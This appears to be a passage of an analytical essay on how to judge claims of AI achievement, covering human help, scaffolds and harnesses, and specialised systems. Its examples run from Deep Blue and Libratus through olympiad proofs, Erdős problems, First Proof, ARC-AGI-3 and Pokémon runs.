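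Kasparov's camp also suspected IBM's team of changing Deep Blue between games, which the rules allowed. In *A new era*, a book written from Kasparov's side, Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich thought that between the first two games the team had changed parameters in the scoring functions, which rate chess positions. They complained that they could never be sure which Deep Blue Kasparov would face. IBM's team later said that it had used the breaks between games to correct weaknesses that showed up during the match.

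The timing of the moves added to the suspicion. Deep Blue usually took three or four minutes, but in Game 2 it spent about 15 minutes on one move. Schaeffer and Plaat say this was the bishop move to e4, while Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich say it was an exchange of bishops two moves earlier. Spectators could time the machine but could not see what it was calculating.

Computer logs could show whether a human had helped during the games, and Kasparov asked for them. Chandrasekaran (1997), in *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer*, reported that IBM agreed on 10 May, the day of Game 5, to give a copy to a neutral party. The next day, after winning the match, IBM said it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. The team's leader, Chung-Jen Tan, said the computer had received no human help during the games. Two weeks later, Kasparov wrote in Time magazine that he still did not have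 the complete printouts.

IBM eventually published the logs on its website. The logs for Game 2 show that at move 36 the program first favoured the queen move, then scored it lower as the search went deeper, and finally switched to a pawn exchange. It played the bishop move next. The developers' 2002 technical paper describes a rule that gave the program extra time when the score of its preferred move dropped. This fits the explanation Schaeffer and Plaat gave in 1997, when they also pointed out that the draw was too deep for the program's search to find.

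These logs contain no sign that a person chose any of the computer's moves, and nobody has produced evidence that one did. But IBM kept the logs itself and published them long after the argument began. Checking them against a copy that a neutral party had held since the match would have given much stronger evidence.

People supplied the decisive move of Game 6 before the game began. Kasparov played a pawn move that invites White to sacrifice a knight, expecting the computer to retreat instead. Deep Blue made the sacrifice at once and won in 19 moves. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes Kasparov's later conclusion that "the move was already put in". Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster who helped IBM, confirmed in a 2009 interview with *New in Chess* that on the morning of the game the team had added the sacrifice to the opening book, the list of replies the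 program plays without calculating.

On the available evidence, Deep Blue would have complied with a modern rule that bans human help while the system is playing. It would have broken a rule that requires developers to finalize the system before the contest starts, as one of the Manifold questions about the olympiad does, because the team fixed the bug after Game 1. An olympiad developer who repaired a system overnight between the two papers would likewise comply with the first rule and break the second.

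Kasparov learned from each game and discussed it with his helpers, while Deep Blue could improve only if its programmers changed it. That is a fair reason to allow changes during a match, as the 1997 rules did. But the computer did not work out the knight sacrifice itself, so that move should not count as evidence of what Deep Blue could find without help.

Kasparov asked for a rematch with an independent organiser and the logs of ten earlier Deep Blue games, played with his representative present. IBM declined and retired the machine. The request was reasonable because IBM had been his opponent and, as the match's sponsor, had also paid the officials.

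### Libratus and the Gemini video

A program can also make the changes between sessions, as one did for Libratus, a poker system that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2017, Libratus beat four professionals over 20 days and 120,000 hands of two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em. The professionals compared notes each evening and looked for weaknesses in its play. Each night a program analysed the gaps they had exploited, and a supercomputer calculated better responses for the three most important ones.

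The university described Libratus's nightly repairs when the match ended, and Brown and Sandholm published the method in Science that December. They say an algorithm chose which gaps in the strategy to fill and filled them. Libratus would therefore satisfy a ban on human help but break a rule that the system must stay the same throughout the contest. AlphaProof also did this kind of learning during the 2024 olympiad. A drafter who wants to allow it should ban only changes made by people.

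In December 2023, Google released a video of its new Gemini model that left out information about the prompts. In the six-minute film, Gemini appears to watch a person's hands and discuss what it sees, in speech and without delay. In one scene the person silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game.

The note under the video said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. It did not mention that the model had received still images and typed prompts, which a Google developer blog showed the same day. The prompt for the hand gestures contained three photographs, a question about what the person was doing and a hint that it was a game. Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had used stills and text, and Bloomberg reported this the day after the release. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied that the prompts and outputs were real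 but shortened.

He may well have been right, but real outputs don't make the film an accurate record of the conversation. The demonstration supports a claim that Gemini could identify the game from three photographs and a hint, but not that it recognised the game unprompted from live video. A resolver who had watched only the film could easily have believed the second claim, although the prompts were already public.

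### The Erdős problems

Research mathematics has no rules or board to separate one contributor's work from everyone else's, as chess does for a player's moves. A proof may combine a theorem from an old paper, a suggestion from a conversation and a calculation by a machine.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which Bloom's website listed as "open" only because he did not know of a solution.

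According to Scientific American, the search began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to check the literature on one of the problems, and it gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

Finding the existing proofs was useful, since many of these results are hard to locate. But even a complete transcript with no hints would not have made the original claim true, because people had written the proofs years earlier. A question about whether an AI has solved an open Erdős problem should resolve no on these ten problems. The resolver also can't rely on the website's labels alone, because a problem changes from "open" to "solved" whether somebody proves it or finds an old proof.

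Tao and others now keep a public register of AI contributions to the problems. It lists AI-produced solutions separately from literature searches, joint work with people and formalizations of existing proofs. Scientific American reported that, according to the register, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to solved status since October.

According to a passage from the magazine that Human Progress reprints, most of the help was literature search. In many other cases, models combined known theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with mathematicians. In at least two cases, a model built an original and valid proof of an unsolved problem with little human input. A count of AI successes could therefore be about 100 or as few as two, depending on how much human work the question allows.

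Erdős problem 367 is an example of work divided between people and AI. *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, by dwohnitmok, summarises Tao's account of how the mathematician Wouter van Doorn proposed a disproof, Tao asked Google's Gemini Deep Think to verify an identity that the argument needed, and Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's Aristotle to formalize the proof in Lean. AI did real work on two parts of the result, but "AI disproves Erdős problem 367" would be a poor description because the disproof began with a person.

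Google DeepMind has also run a research system called Aletheia on 700 of the open problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the method as AI screening combined with human confirmation. DeepMind reported that its mathematicians graded 200 candidate answers and judged 63 technically correct, though only 13 of those answered the question as intended. It initially counted five of the 13 as apparently new and eight as already in the literature.

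The mathematicians' involvement does not necessarily disqualify the five. DeepMind also reported the failures, so the mathematicians were closer to grading the system's answers than to selecting answers for it.

### First Proof and its rules on autonomy

The First Proof project tries to prevent AI systems from relying on old papers or human suggestions. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten problems from their own research. They had solved all ten but had not put the answers on the internet. They kept their solutions encrypted until 13 February 2026, about a week after they released the problems.

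They wanted to find out whether AI systems could solve research problems without an expert involved. In their own preliminary tests, they gave each system one chance to answer and did not reply to it, although they expected that a conversation would have produced better answers. They did not impose this rule on the public and asked only that participants ideally share a complete transcript.

The entries from OpenAI and Google show how much this left open. OpenAI said it ran an unreleased model on the problems with "limited human supervision". By its own account, its staff gave the model no ideas for proofs, but they asked it to expand some of its proofs after feedback from experts, and they passed messages between it and ChatGPT for checking and presentation. For some problems, they also chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI at first thought six of its ten answers were probably correct,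 then withdrew one.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, claimed it had worked without human intervention, and published the prompts and outputs. Most of the experts DeepMind consulted judged six of the answers correct, though they disagreed about one.

The dispute over OpenAI's entry is about whether the expert feedback counts as human help. A request for more detail arguably adds no mathematics, and journal referees routinely make such requests without becoming co-authors. But an expert who asks for detail at a particular step also shows the model where the weak point is. If the first version of a proof had a gap and the second did not, the request may have led to the correction. A judge would need both versions and the exact wording of the feedback to decide.

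The manual exchange with ChatGPT is easier to judge. If a person copied each message unchanged and followed a fixed procedure, a program could have done the same job. If the person decided which criticisms to pass on, they were steering the model.

First Proof later listed the autonomy of the first-round entries as "not verified". For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves, so Abouzaid and colleagues call those systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed". The entrants were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds from university teams, all using publicly available models. Each system received the ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further interaction. It also had to log everything it read and wrote, including its reasoning tokens.

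The organisers started a new cloud computer for each system, copied in the code and the problems, collected the output and shut the computer down. Only the operator could connect to it from outside, but the system could send requests to the AI companies' servers. The organisers could not see what happened inside those servers, which is perhaps why they wrote "near-guaranteed". It is hard to imagine a person secretly helping there, given ten research problems and a 24-hour limit, but the set-up alone could not rule it out.

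At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. One scaffold returned nothing for Problem 6 because of a technical fault, so the referees graded 39 solutions instead of 40. These results are good evidence of what the systems could do alone, but they don't cover choosing the question, which the organisers consider at least as important as proving the answer.

First Proof applied the strict rules only to its benchmark. In June it also began a separate public experiment, in which it did not verify autonomy. It again asked participants for a complete transcript showing any human involvement, and this time also asked for a record of the tokens or money they used. Results from that experiment should not count as results of First Proof's own tests.

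### Scales of autonomy

"With some human help" can mean so many things that several groups have proposed scales for describing it. In February 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one for mathematics that rates each result with a letter and a number. The letter shows who did the work: H for mainly humans, C for humans and AI in collaboration, and A for AI working essentially alone. The number rates the result's mathematical significance from 0 to 4, where 0 means negligible novelty, 2 means publishable research and 4 means a landmark breakthrough.

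The separate ratings help with the October 2025 claim. ChatGPT may have found the references with little guidance, but all the mathematics came from human papers, so the solutions rate H. The significance rating is 0 because the search added nothing new to the mathematics, however important the original papers may have been. Weil's post described something closer to A, with a significance of at least 1.

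OpenAI's First Proof entry is harder to rate because OpenAI's general description of the process isn't detailed enough to rate each proof. A proof the model wrote in one attempt, with no feedback, would rate A. Any proof it revised after an expert's comments fits better under C, unless the transcript shows that the comments made no difference to the argument. The significance would probably be 0 or 1 in most cases, since Abouzaid and colleagues say that many of their questions were not important enough to publish on their own.

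DeepMind gave its highest autonomy rating, an A, to a paper whose mathematical content came from Aletheia. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* says that the system calculated quantities called eigenweights without human intervention, but that the research team had set it this task. An A therefore doesn't mean that an AI chose what to study.

Other scales number their levels of autonomy, and the same number can mean different things. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), Level 4 is the highest, and a person still periodically reads the agent's reports and changes its plan. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which covers science in general, a Level 4 system runs a whole research programme within a broad area set by people, and Level 5 is higher. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also ends at L4, but uses it for autonomous research and places work that people steer or verify at L1 and L2. A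 question that requires "Level 4 autonomy" is unusable unless it names the scale.

Some researchers don't regard autonomy as the goal. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) presents a Google system that lets a mathematician direct several AI agents while they work, instead of waiting for a finished answer. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that AI tools will accomplish some research tasks "with some level of human supervision". A theorem from such a collaboration is excellent evidence that AI is useful to mathematicians, but it can't count as the work of an AI alone, even if the mathematician contributed only a few sentences.

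### What evidence settles the matter

The judge should start with the full transcript of every conversation that contributed to the result, including abandoned ones. A person may learn from a failed conversation which approach to suggest in the next one. If the developer publishes only the successful conversation, that suggestion looks like part of an ordinary prompt. The transcript should also contain the first complete draft, so that readers can see what changed after each human message.

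Logs record what a transcript leaves out, such as restarts, software changes and when people connected to the system. Each entry needs a timestamp, and the log should identify the software version. The log should go to a neutral party during the run, with an agreed release date. IBM's 1997 offer had no such date, so depositing the logs did nothing to settle the argument.

The developer should fix the prompts before seeing the problems and publish a hash of them. The same applies to any standard replies, such as "check your proof and correct any errors". Sending that reply after every draft gives the system no information about the particular proof, but if staff send it only after drafts they think are wrong, they are telling the system that it made a mistake.

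An observer can confirm that nobody typed anything else, but only with a view of the system's inputs. The audience in New York watched Kasparov's face on a large screen and learned nothing about what was happening inside Deep Blue. For a modern system, the observer needs to see the incoming connections and the messages that pass between the programs. An outsider running the test, as First Proof did, is better still, but this is usually possible only with models that the public can use.

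For an unreleased model, the developer can let the observer enter the problems and collect the answers on the company's premises. Without such access, readers have only the developer's word that no human helped, which may be enough for those who trust the company. If a question requires autonomy, its resolver should ask for the transcript and the logs, and treat autonomy as unproven if the developer refuses.

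## Crediting the model or the system built around it

People can also help a system before the run by writing the scaffold around the model. The transcript then shows no human messages, even if the model relied heavily on an engineer's instructions and tools. When a question names a model, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resolver must decide whether a success counts if the model achieved it only inside someone else's program.

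### How a scaffold works

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a scaffold for olympiad proofs. The program sends the problem to a language model and asks for a rigorous proof, then asks the model to improve its draft. Next, it sends the draft back to the same model with instructions to act as an olympiad grader, check every step and list the faults. The model must quote each faulty passage and classify it as a critical error or a gap in the justification. The program returns this list to the model, asks for a corrected proof and checks the new version. It accepts a proof after five clean checks and gives up on one that keeps failing.

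The loop itself contains no mathematics. It helps because a model can do only limited reasoning in each reply, and because first drafts often contain errors that the model can find when told to look.

Human knowledge of the task can enter at any of these steps. The opening prompt may name a technique, and the grading instructions may warn about mistakes in earlier drafts. In a video game, the scaffold may include a tool that finds routes or add information to the screenshot that a player would have to work out. A developer who sees the system get stuck can add what it lacked and start again.

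### Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 olympiad

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and five other models on the 2025 olympiad problems, using a knockout bracket to choose each proof from 32 drafts. Each model attempted all six problems four times. Two judges graded each anonymized proof against a marking scheme that MathArena's own experts had written. Gemini averaged 13.3 points out of 42, below the 19 needed for bronze. It averaged five of the seven points on Problem 3 and four on Problem 5, but scored zero on Problems 2 and 6. One pass through the problems cost about $108. GPT-5 did best, with 16 points.

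Even the 13.3 points include help from a scaffold. One judge looked at some of the raw drafts, found many very weak, and estimated that without the bracket the models would have scored below 10% (about four points).

Huang and Yang report that their loop solved five of the six problems with the same Gemini model. Five complete proofs are worth 35 points, exactly the gold cut-off. (Their paper gives the accuracy as about 85.7%, but 35 out of 42 is 83.3%.) They later got the same result with Grok-4 and GPT-5. They published the proofs word for word, so anyone can check them, but the olympiad's markers did not grade them.

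The scores of 13.3 and 35 measure somewhat different things. MathArena averaged four runs, including the bad ones, while Huang and Yang present a successful proof for each solved problem. They also give no dollar cost, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the loop's design and how much from extra computation.

Huang and Yang's first Gemini proofs of Problems 1 and 2 also relied on hints in the prompt, which were to use induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. They argue that such general hints only shorten the search. But Evan Chen's reference solution to Problem 1, which Epoch AI quotes, uses induction to reduce the problem to the case of three lines. So the hint gave Gemini the right method for a problem that no public model had solved in MathArena's test, as Epoch AI noted.

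Huang and Yang then removed the hints, left the code unchanged and, with more compute, obtained proofs of both problems. This is good evidence that the model didn't need the hints, though it may have needed many more attempts without them. If a question bans hints about particular problems, the original version earns credit only for Problems 3, 4 and 5. That gives it 21 points, enough for a bronze medal, while the later version reaches gold if its proofs are correct.

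Google DeepMind also added "some general hints and tips" on approaching olympiad problems to its officially graded system's instructions and gave the model a collection of good solutions, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. General advice for all six problems reveals much less than a technique chosen for one of them. Still, DeepMind's result would not count under a question that bans olympiad-specific instructions.

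Epoch AI complained that nobody had independently verified the result, and this is still true of the olympiad proofs. But MathArena later ran Huang and Yang's public code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, held after the code's release. With the scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants. Alone it scored 57.7%, enough for 92nd. The test used the same model both times and outside graders, so it supports the claim that the scaffold makes a large difference.

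All three models failed Problem 6 of the olympiad even with the scaffold. Gemini's published attempt relies on a false statement about where tiles can lie to conclude that the obvious answer, 4,048, is the best possible. The same model writes and checks each proof, so it may miss the same mistake twice. Huang and Yang suggest having different models check each other's work.

The paper's original title was *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. When Huang and Yang added the other two models, they changed the title to credit the pipeline. Both titles are defensible because Gemini wrote every line of its proofs but could not produce them reliably on its own.

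### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The two harnesses that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 differ mainly in what the model can remember. Memory matters because a player has to learn each game's rules by trying things. After each action, the harness sends the model the game's new state and prompts it for another action.

OpenAI had criticised the official harness two months earlier. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and short notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

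Bigio and Sanders kept the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. Compaction summarizes a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test itself and estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

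In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with both approaches. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between turns and uses OpenAI's compaction. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games at each reasoning setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
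|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings as well as different harnesses. At the high setting, Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and 54.8% with the Standard harness. Switching reasoning off made little difference with the Provider Adapter. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

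ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the "apples-to-apples" figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person can, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter score to measure, separately, how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It now publishes both scores and says it does not claim Astra is AGI.

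OpenAI recommends tests that keep the reasoning and use compaction, because it trains its models that way and customers use them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% figure and says that Astra has saturated the benchmark. The page also quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who says that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, a figure that also comes from a Provider Adapter run.

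News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had published this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

Suppose the question is whether ARC Prize will report a score of at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 for any AI by the end of 2026. It should resolve yes, because ARC Prize ran the test and published the 99.9% score, and the question doesn't mention a harness. If the question specifies the Standard harness, or is about how much Astra improved on an earlier model tested with that harness, the resolver has to use 62.7%.

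### Claude and Gemini playing Pokémon

Unlike the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, the harnesses for Pokémon often contained advice about the game. Anthropic promoted Pokémon as a test of its Claude models in early 2025, and David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, streamed Claude playing Pokémon Red. Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, then set up a similar stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the nearly identical Pokémon Blue.

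By April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far in Pokémon as Claude, in about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. But Julian Bradshaw concluded in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that nobody could tell which model was better because their harnesses differed so much. Both models read the game's screens badly. Gemini received more detailed labels and a map in text form, while Claude had a navigation tool that worked only for places already visible on the screen.

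*Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Joel Z's description of his project, says the harness also read data such as the player's position from the game's memory. A second copy of Gemini planned routes, and a third solved the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, one of the last areas of the game. Every 25 turns, another copy criticised the player's recent moves and suggested next steps, using only the model's existing knowledge of the game.

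Joel Z changed the harness during Gemini's first run. According to a note on the stream that Bradshaw quotes, he added the route-planning agent on 14 April, which enabled Gemini to solve a maze it had been stuck in. Joel Z denied that such changes were cheating. He said he had only improved Gemini's general reasoning and had never given specific hints, except for telling it to talk to one character twice because of a bug. But Bradshaw reports that Joel Z also told Gemini to stay on one floor of the maze and solve it. Gemini left the floor anyway, so this instruction may not have helped, but it was more specific than Joel Z's account suggests.

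Gemini finished the game in May 2025. Joel Z then started a new run with the tools fixed in advance, and promised to intervene only if a system limitation left Gemini completely stuck, in which case he would restart the run. Gemini finished again, in 406 hours instead of 816. The new run used both a newer version of the model and the improved harness, so the times don't show how much each contributed. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), found that changing the model while keeping the harness also had a strong effect.

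Without helpers, models of that period could hardly play. Bradshaw reports that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled to get out of the bedroom where the game begins. *Research Notes*, an account of running all three companies' models from Hershey's basic scaffold, also found that success depended heavily on the tools.

Claude beat Pokémon Red in May 2026, with the Opus 4.7 model. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that Hershey had added tools for enlarging part of the screen and saving screenshots, and had removed some help, including a second Claude that criticised the player and hints about reading the graphics. One commenter pointed out that Opus 4.7 could press more buttons per turn than earlier versions, which makes the step counts hard to compare. Nobody had tested the older models with the new harness. These changes could affect forecasts as well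 as comparisons, since the forecasting site Metaculus had a question on when Claude would beat the game.

Later harnesses gave the models less help. About two months before Claude's win, Gemini finished the game without the map, the prepared route planner or the boulder agent, although it could write its own Python programs to find routes. Anthropic then said that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same game, with a "minimal, vision-only harness", but it did not publish the code or the number of attempts.

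*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post by qingze, tested this claim with a harness of about 800 lines. Fable 5 received only screenshots, its own notes and summaries, and a tool for pressing buttons, and it won the first gym badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40. The logs also showed it using knowledge of the game from its training, even though the prompt told it not to. For example, it expected its rival to choose a particular Pokémon before the rival had chosen. A model can therefore still draw on what it learned about the game in training after the map and route planner are removed.

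### Three rules for giving credit

The strictest rule credits only the bare model, with one prompt and one reply. It would reject both olympiad results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including MathArena's 13.3 points, because a program ran the model many times and chose the answer. The rule doesn't work for games, because something has to send each new screen to the model and press the buttons, and a long game also needs some form of memory. A drafter who wants to test the model alone should name a minimal harness, such as ARC Prize's Standard one.

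A more practical rule is to credit any system that has no parts made for the particular task. The resolver can ask whether each part would still be useful for a different task. Compaction passes this test because it works for any long conversation, but an agent for Victory Road's boulder puzzles does not. Huang and Yang's checking loop is harder to classify because its prompts refer to olympiad grading. Its success in the university contest suggests it's useful for mathematical proofs in general, so it should qualify unless the question defines the task that broadly.

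This rule should allow tools that the model writes for itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside harness that let it run code. During one maze game, Astra wrote programs to find routes, fight and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such help. But Astra wrote the programs after it encountered the game, whereas Joel Z designed the Pokémon agents for Gemini. If the aim is to measure what an AI can work out for itself, only Joel Z's agents should count as outside help.

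The loosest rule counts any automated system, whatever its parts. It's the easiest to apply, since the resolver only needs to know that nobody intervened, but it can admit results the drafter never had in mind. A commenter on Bradshaw's post mentions PokeBotBad, a program with no language model that in February 2017 finished Pokémon Red faster than any human had. Under this rule, a question about whether an AI can beat Pokémon would have resolved yes eight years before Claude tried.

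The table applies the three rules to the main cases, assuming that Huang and Yang's proofs are correct.

| Result | Bare model | No task-specific parts | Any automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold with hints for two problems | No | No | Only if developers may add hints after seeing the problems |
| Olympiad gold without hints | No | Yes | Yes |
| Astra's 62.7%, Standard harness | Only if the question allows a minimal harness | Yes | Yes |
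| Astra's 99.9%, Provider Adapter | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini's first Pokémon win | No | No | No, because the developer intervened |
| Gemini's second Pokémon win | No | No | Yes |
| Fable 5's Pokémon win | Only if the question allows a minimal harness | Unproven without the code | Yes, on Anthropic's description |

If a question is about "an AI" and doesn't mention scaffolds, the resolver should normally credit the whole automated system, because the wording excludes none of its parts. If the question is about a named model, I'm inclined to exclude task-specific parts such as a map or a boulder solver, because credit for those belongs to whoever built them.

 

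### When the scaffold becomes part of the model

All three rules depend on a judge being able to separate the model from the software around it, which is becoming harder. Bigio and Sanders argue that a harness that deletes the model's private reasoning after every move tests the model without something it learned to rely on. They add that tests "rarely measure models in isolation", since someone must always choose the settings and the prompt.

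Google's Deep Think is called a model, although it combines parallel attempts before it answers. Huang and Yang's loop does comparable work, but people call it a scaffold because it runs in a program that anyone can read. A rule that credits only the bare model would accept Deep Think and reject Huang and Yang's system, largely because of who built each one and how they presented it.

This is a strong objection to the bare-model rule. It is a much weaker objection to a rule against task-specific parts, because compaction is equally general whether OpenAI or an outside programmer supplies it, and a list of Pokémon routes is equally specific either way. Training is still a problem for that rule. A system would fail it if a developer typed a walkthrough into the prompt, but Fable 5 had apparently learned much of the same information in training, where a judge can't inspect it.

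A common harness is still useful despite this objection. The Standard harness may put Astra at a disadvantage, but the score still shows how the model performs under a memory limit that applies to every competitor. A developer's own software also isn't always the best choice for its model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and in a general harness called Terminus-2. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the small Haiku 4.5 model scored 45% in Claude Code and 8% in Terminus-2. But on SWE-Bench-Multilingual, the larger Opus 4.6 did better in Terminus-2, scoring 80% against 66.7% in Claude Code.

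The choice of harness changed which of two models scored higher on SWE-Bench-Multilingual. Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.6 in Terminus-2, 80% to 73.3%, but lost in Claude Code, 66.7% to 69.3%. Neither harness was made for that benchmark, so banning task-specific parts would not settle which model is better.

A question that compares models should therefore name the harness and its version. The tester may still need exceptions. In one of its game benchmarks, Epoch AI triggers compaction at 250,000 tokens for every model except the Claude Fable series, the only one it found to benefit significantly from a higher limit. A drafter can accept such exceptions if the tester publishes them before the run. For a question about what customers can do with a product, it is better to specify the developer's default settings on a stated date and allow no changes once the system has received the task.

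## Deciding whether a specialised system counts

A rule against task-specific parts covers the software around a model, but a developer can also specialise the model itself by training it for one task. Some questions therefore require a "general" or "general-purpose" AI. "General" can mean at least three things:

- **Breadth:** one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, does many different tasks.
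- **Untargeted training:** the developer did not train the system for the task in question.
- **No single-domain parts:** every component would also work on other subjects.

A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A chatbot trained on thousands of olympiad problems can also write letters and computer code, so it has breadth despite its targeted training. A chatbot that sends every chess position to a chess engine may have had no chess training, but it relies on a single-domain part.

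### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem in DeepMind's 2024 olympiad run, fails all three conditions. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. The engine starts with the facts in the problem, adds everything that follows from them, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. If the engine hasn't reached the desired conclusion, the language model proposes an extra point for the diagram and the engine tries again.

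Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. Two lines, a and b, meet at X, and the problem is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. This may be hard to prove directly, so the language model proposes a new point, X′, where a meets the circle. If the engine can prove that X′ also lies on b, then X′ and X are the same point, because two different lines meet only once. X therefore lies on the circle.

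The full system runs several searches at once, using language models of different sizes, and the searches share the facts they prove. DeepMind trained these models on about 300 million theorems that the engine had derived from random diagrams. Some of the models started as versions of Gemini specialised in mathematics, while others learned only AlphaGeometry's own formal language. That language can express 88% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The rest involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an arbitrary number of points.

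On those 25 years of problems, which the team split into 50, the engine alone solved 16 and the full system solved 42. Chervonyi and colleagues put the average gold medallist at 40.9 and conclude that the system has "surpassed an average gold medalist in solving Olympiad geometry problems". This result doesn't show how such a system would do on a whole olympiad paper. Two perfect geometry solutions earn 14 points, which since 2021 would have won a bronze medal once and no medal in the other years. A question about an AI winning olympiad gold should not resolve yes just because the paper's title contains the words "gold medalist".

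The resolver may also need to find out when the developer added each feature. The original AlphaGeometry could not express the 2024 geometry problem, which involves a sum of angles or lengths, and the new version has extra vocabulary for such problems. If the team added this vocabulary after reading the problem, it adapted the system to the test, whereas adding it before the contest would have prepared the system for a type of problem that comes up occasionally.

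Removing the engine would not make AlphaGeometry 2 a general system. Chervonyi and colleagues found that their language models could also write full proofs, and they see potential for such models to work without external tools. A version without the engine might have no part that is obviously specific to geometry, but it would still have been trained largely on geometry.

The 2024 score of 28 came from two separate programs. AlphaProof's three solutions were worth 21 points, enough only for bronze. If a question requires "an AI system" to reach silver, the resolver has to decide whether two specialised programs count as one system. That wording doesn't exclude the pair, but "a single model" would.

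### What OpenAI and DeepMind said about their 2025 models

Alexander Wei said that OpenAI's model had reached olympiad gold through general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) and more test-time compute, "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". Noam Brown, who had helped to build the poker AI Libratus, wrote that "this isn't an IMO-specific model" and contrasted it with AIs for Go and poker that master one domain and do little else.

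Both statements describe the method and the kind of model, but not the training data. They could be true even if the model had been trained on every past olympiad problem, because a developer can apply a general technique to any data. Willison's summary in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, that the model "wasn't trained specifically for IMO problems", goes a little further than Brown's words. Brown called the problems "the perfect challenge" for new techniques aimed at tasks whose results are hard to check. In the posts that Willison quotes, neither Wei nor Brown gives this model's score on anything outside mathematics, so readers have to trust that its abilities are broad.

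Google DeepMind disclosed more about its gold-level model. Luong and Lockhart write that the team "additionally trained this version of Gemini" with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more problem-solving and theorem-proving data. The team also gave the model "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems" and the general hints on olympiad problems. The acknowledgements thank about 50 experts for "providing data and evaluations".

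This wording doesn't specify how many of the solutions came from past olympiads, or whether the model could look them up during the contest or only learned from them beforehand. The announcement also doesn't give this version's results on other subjects. Extra training in one area can make a model worse in others, so Gemini's general reputation is not enough to show that this version still performed well across subjects.

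| System | Breadth | Untargeted training | No single-domain parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 model | Claimed, without results on other subjects | Unproven | Yes, on OpenAI's account that it used no tools |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | Likely, but not shown for this version | No | Yes, unless the collection of solutions counts as a part |
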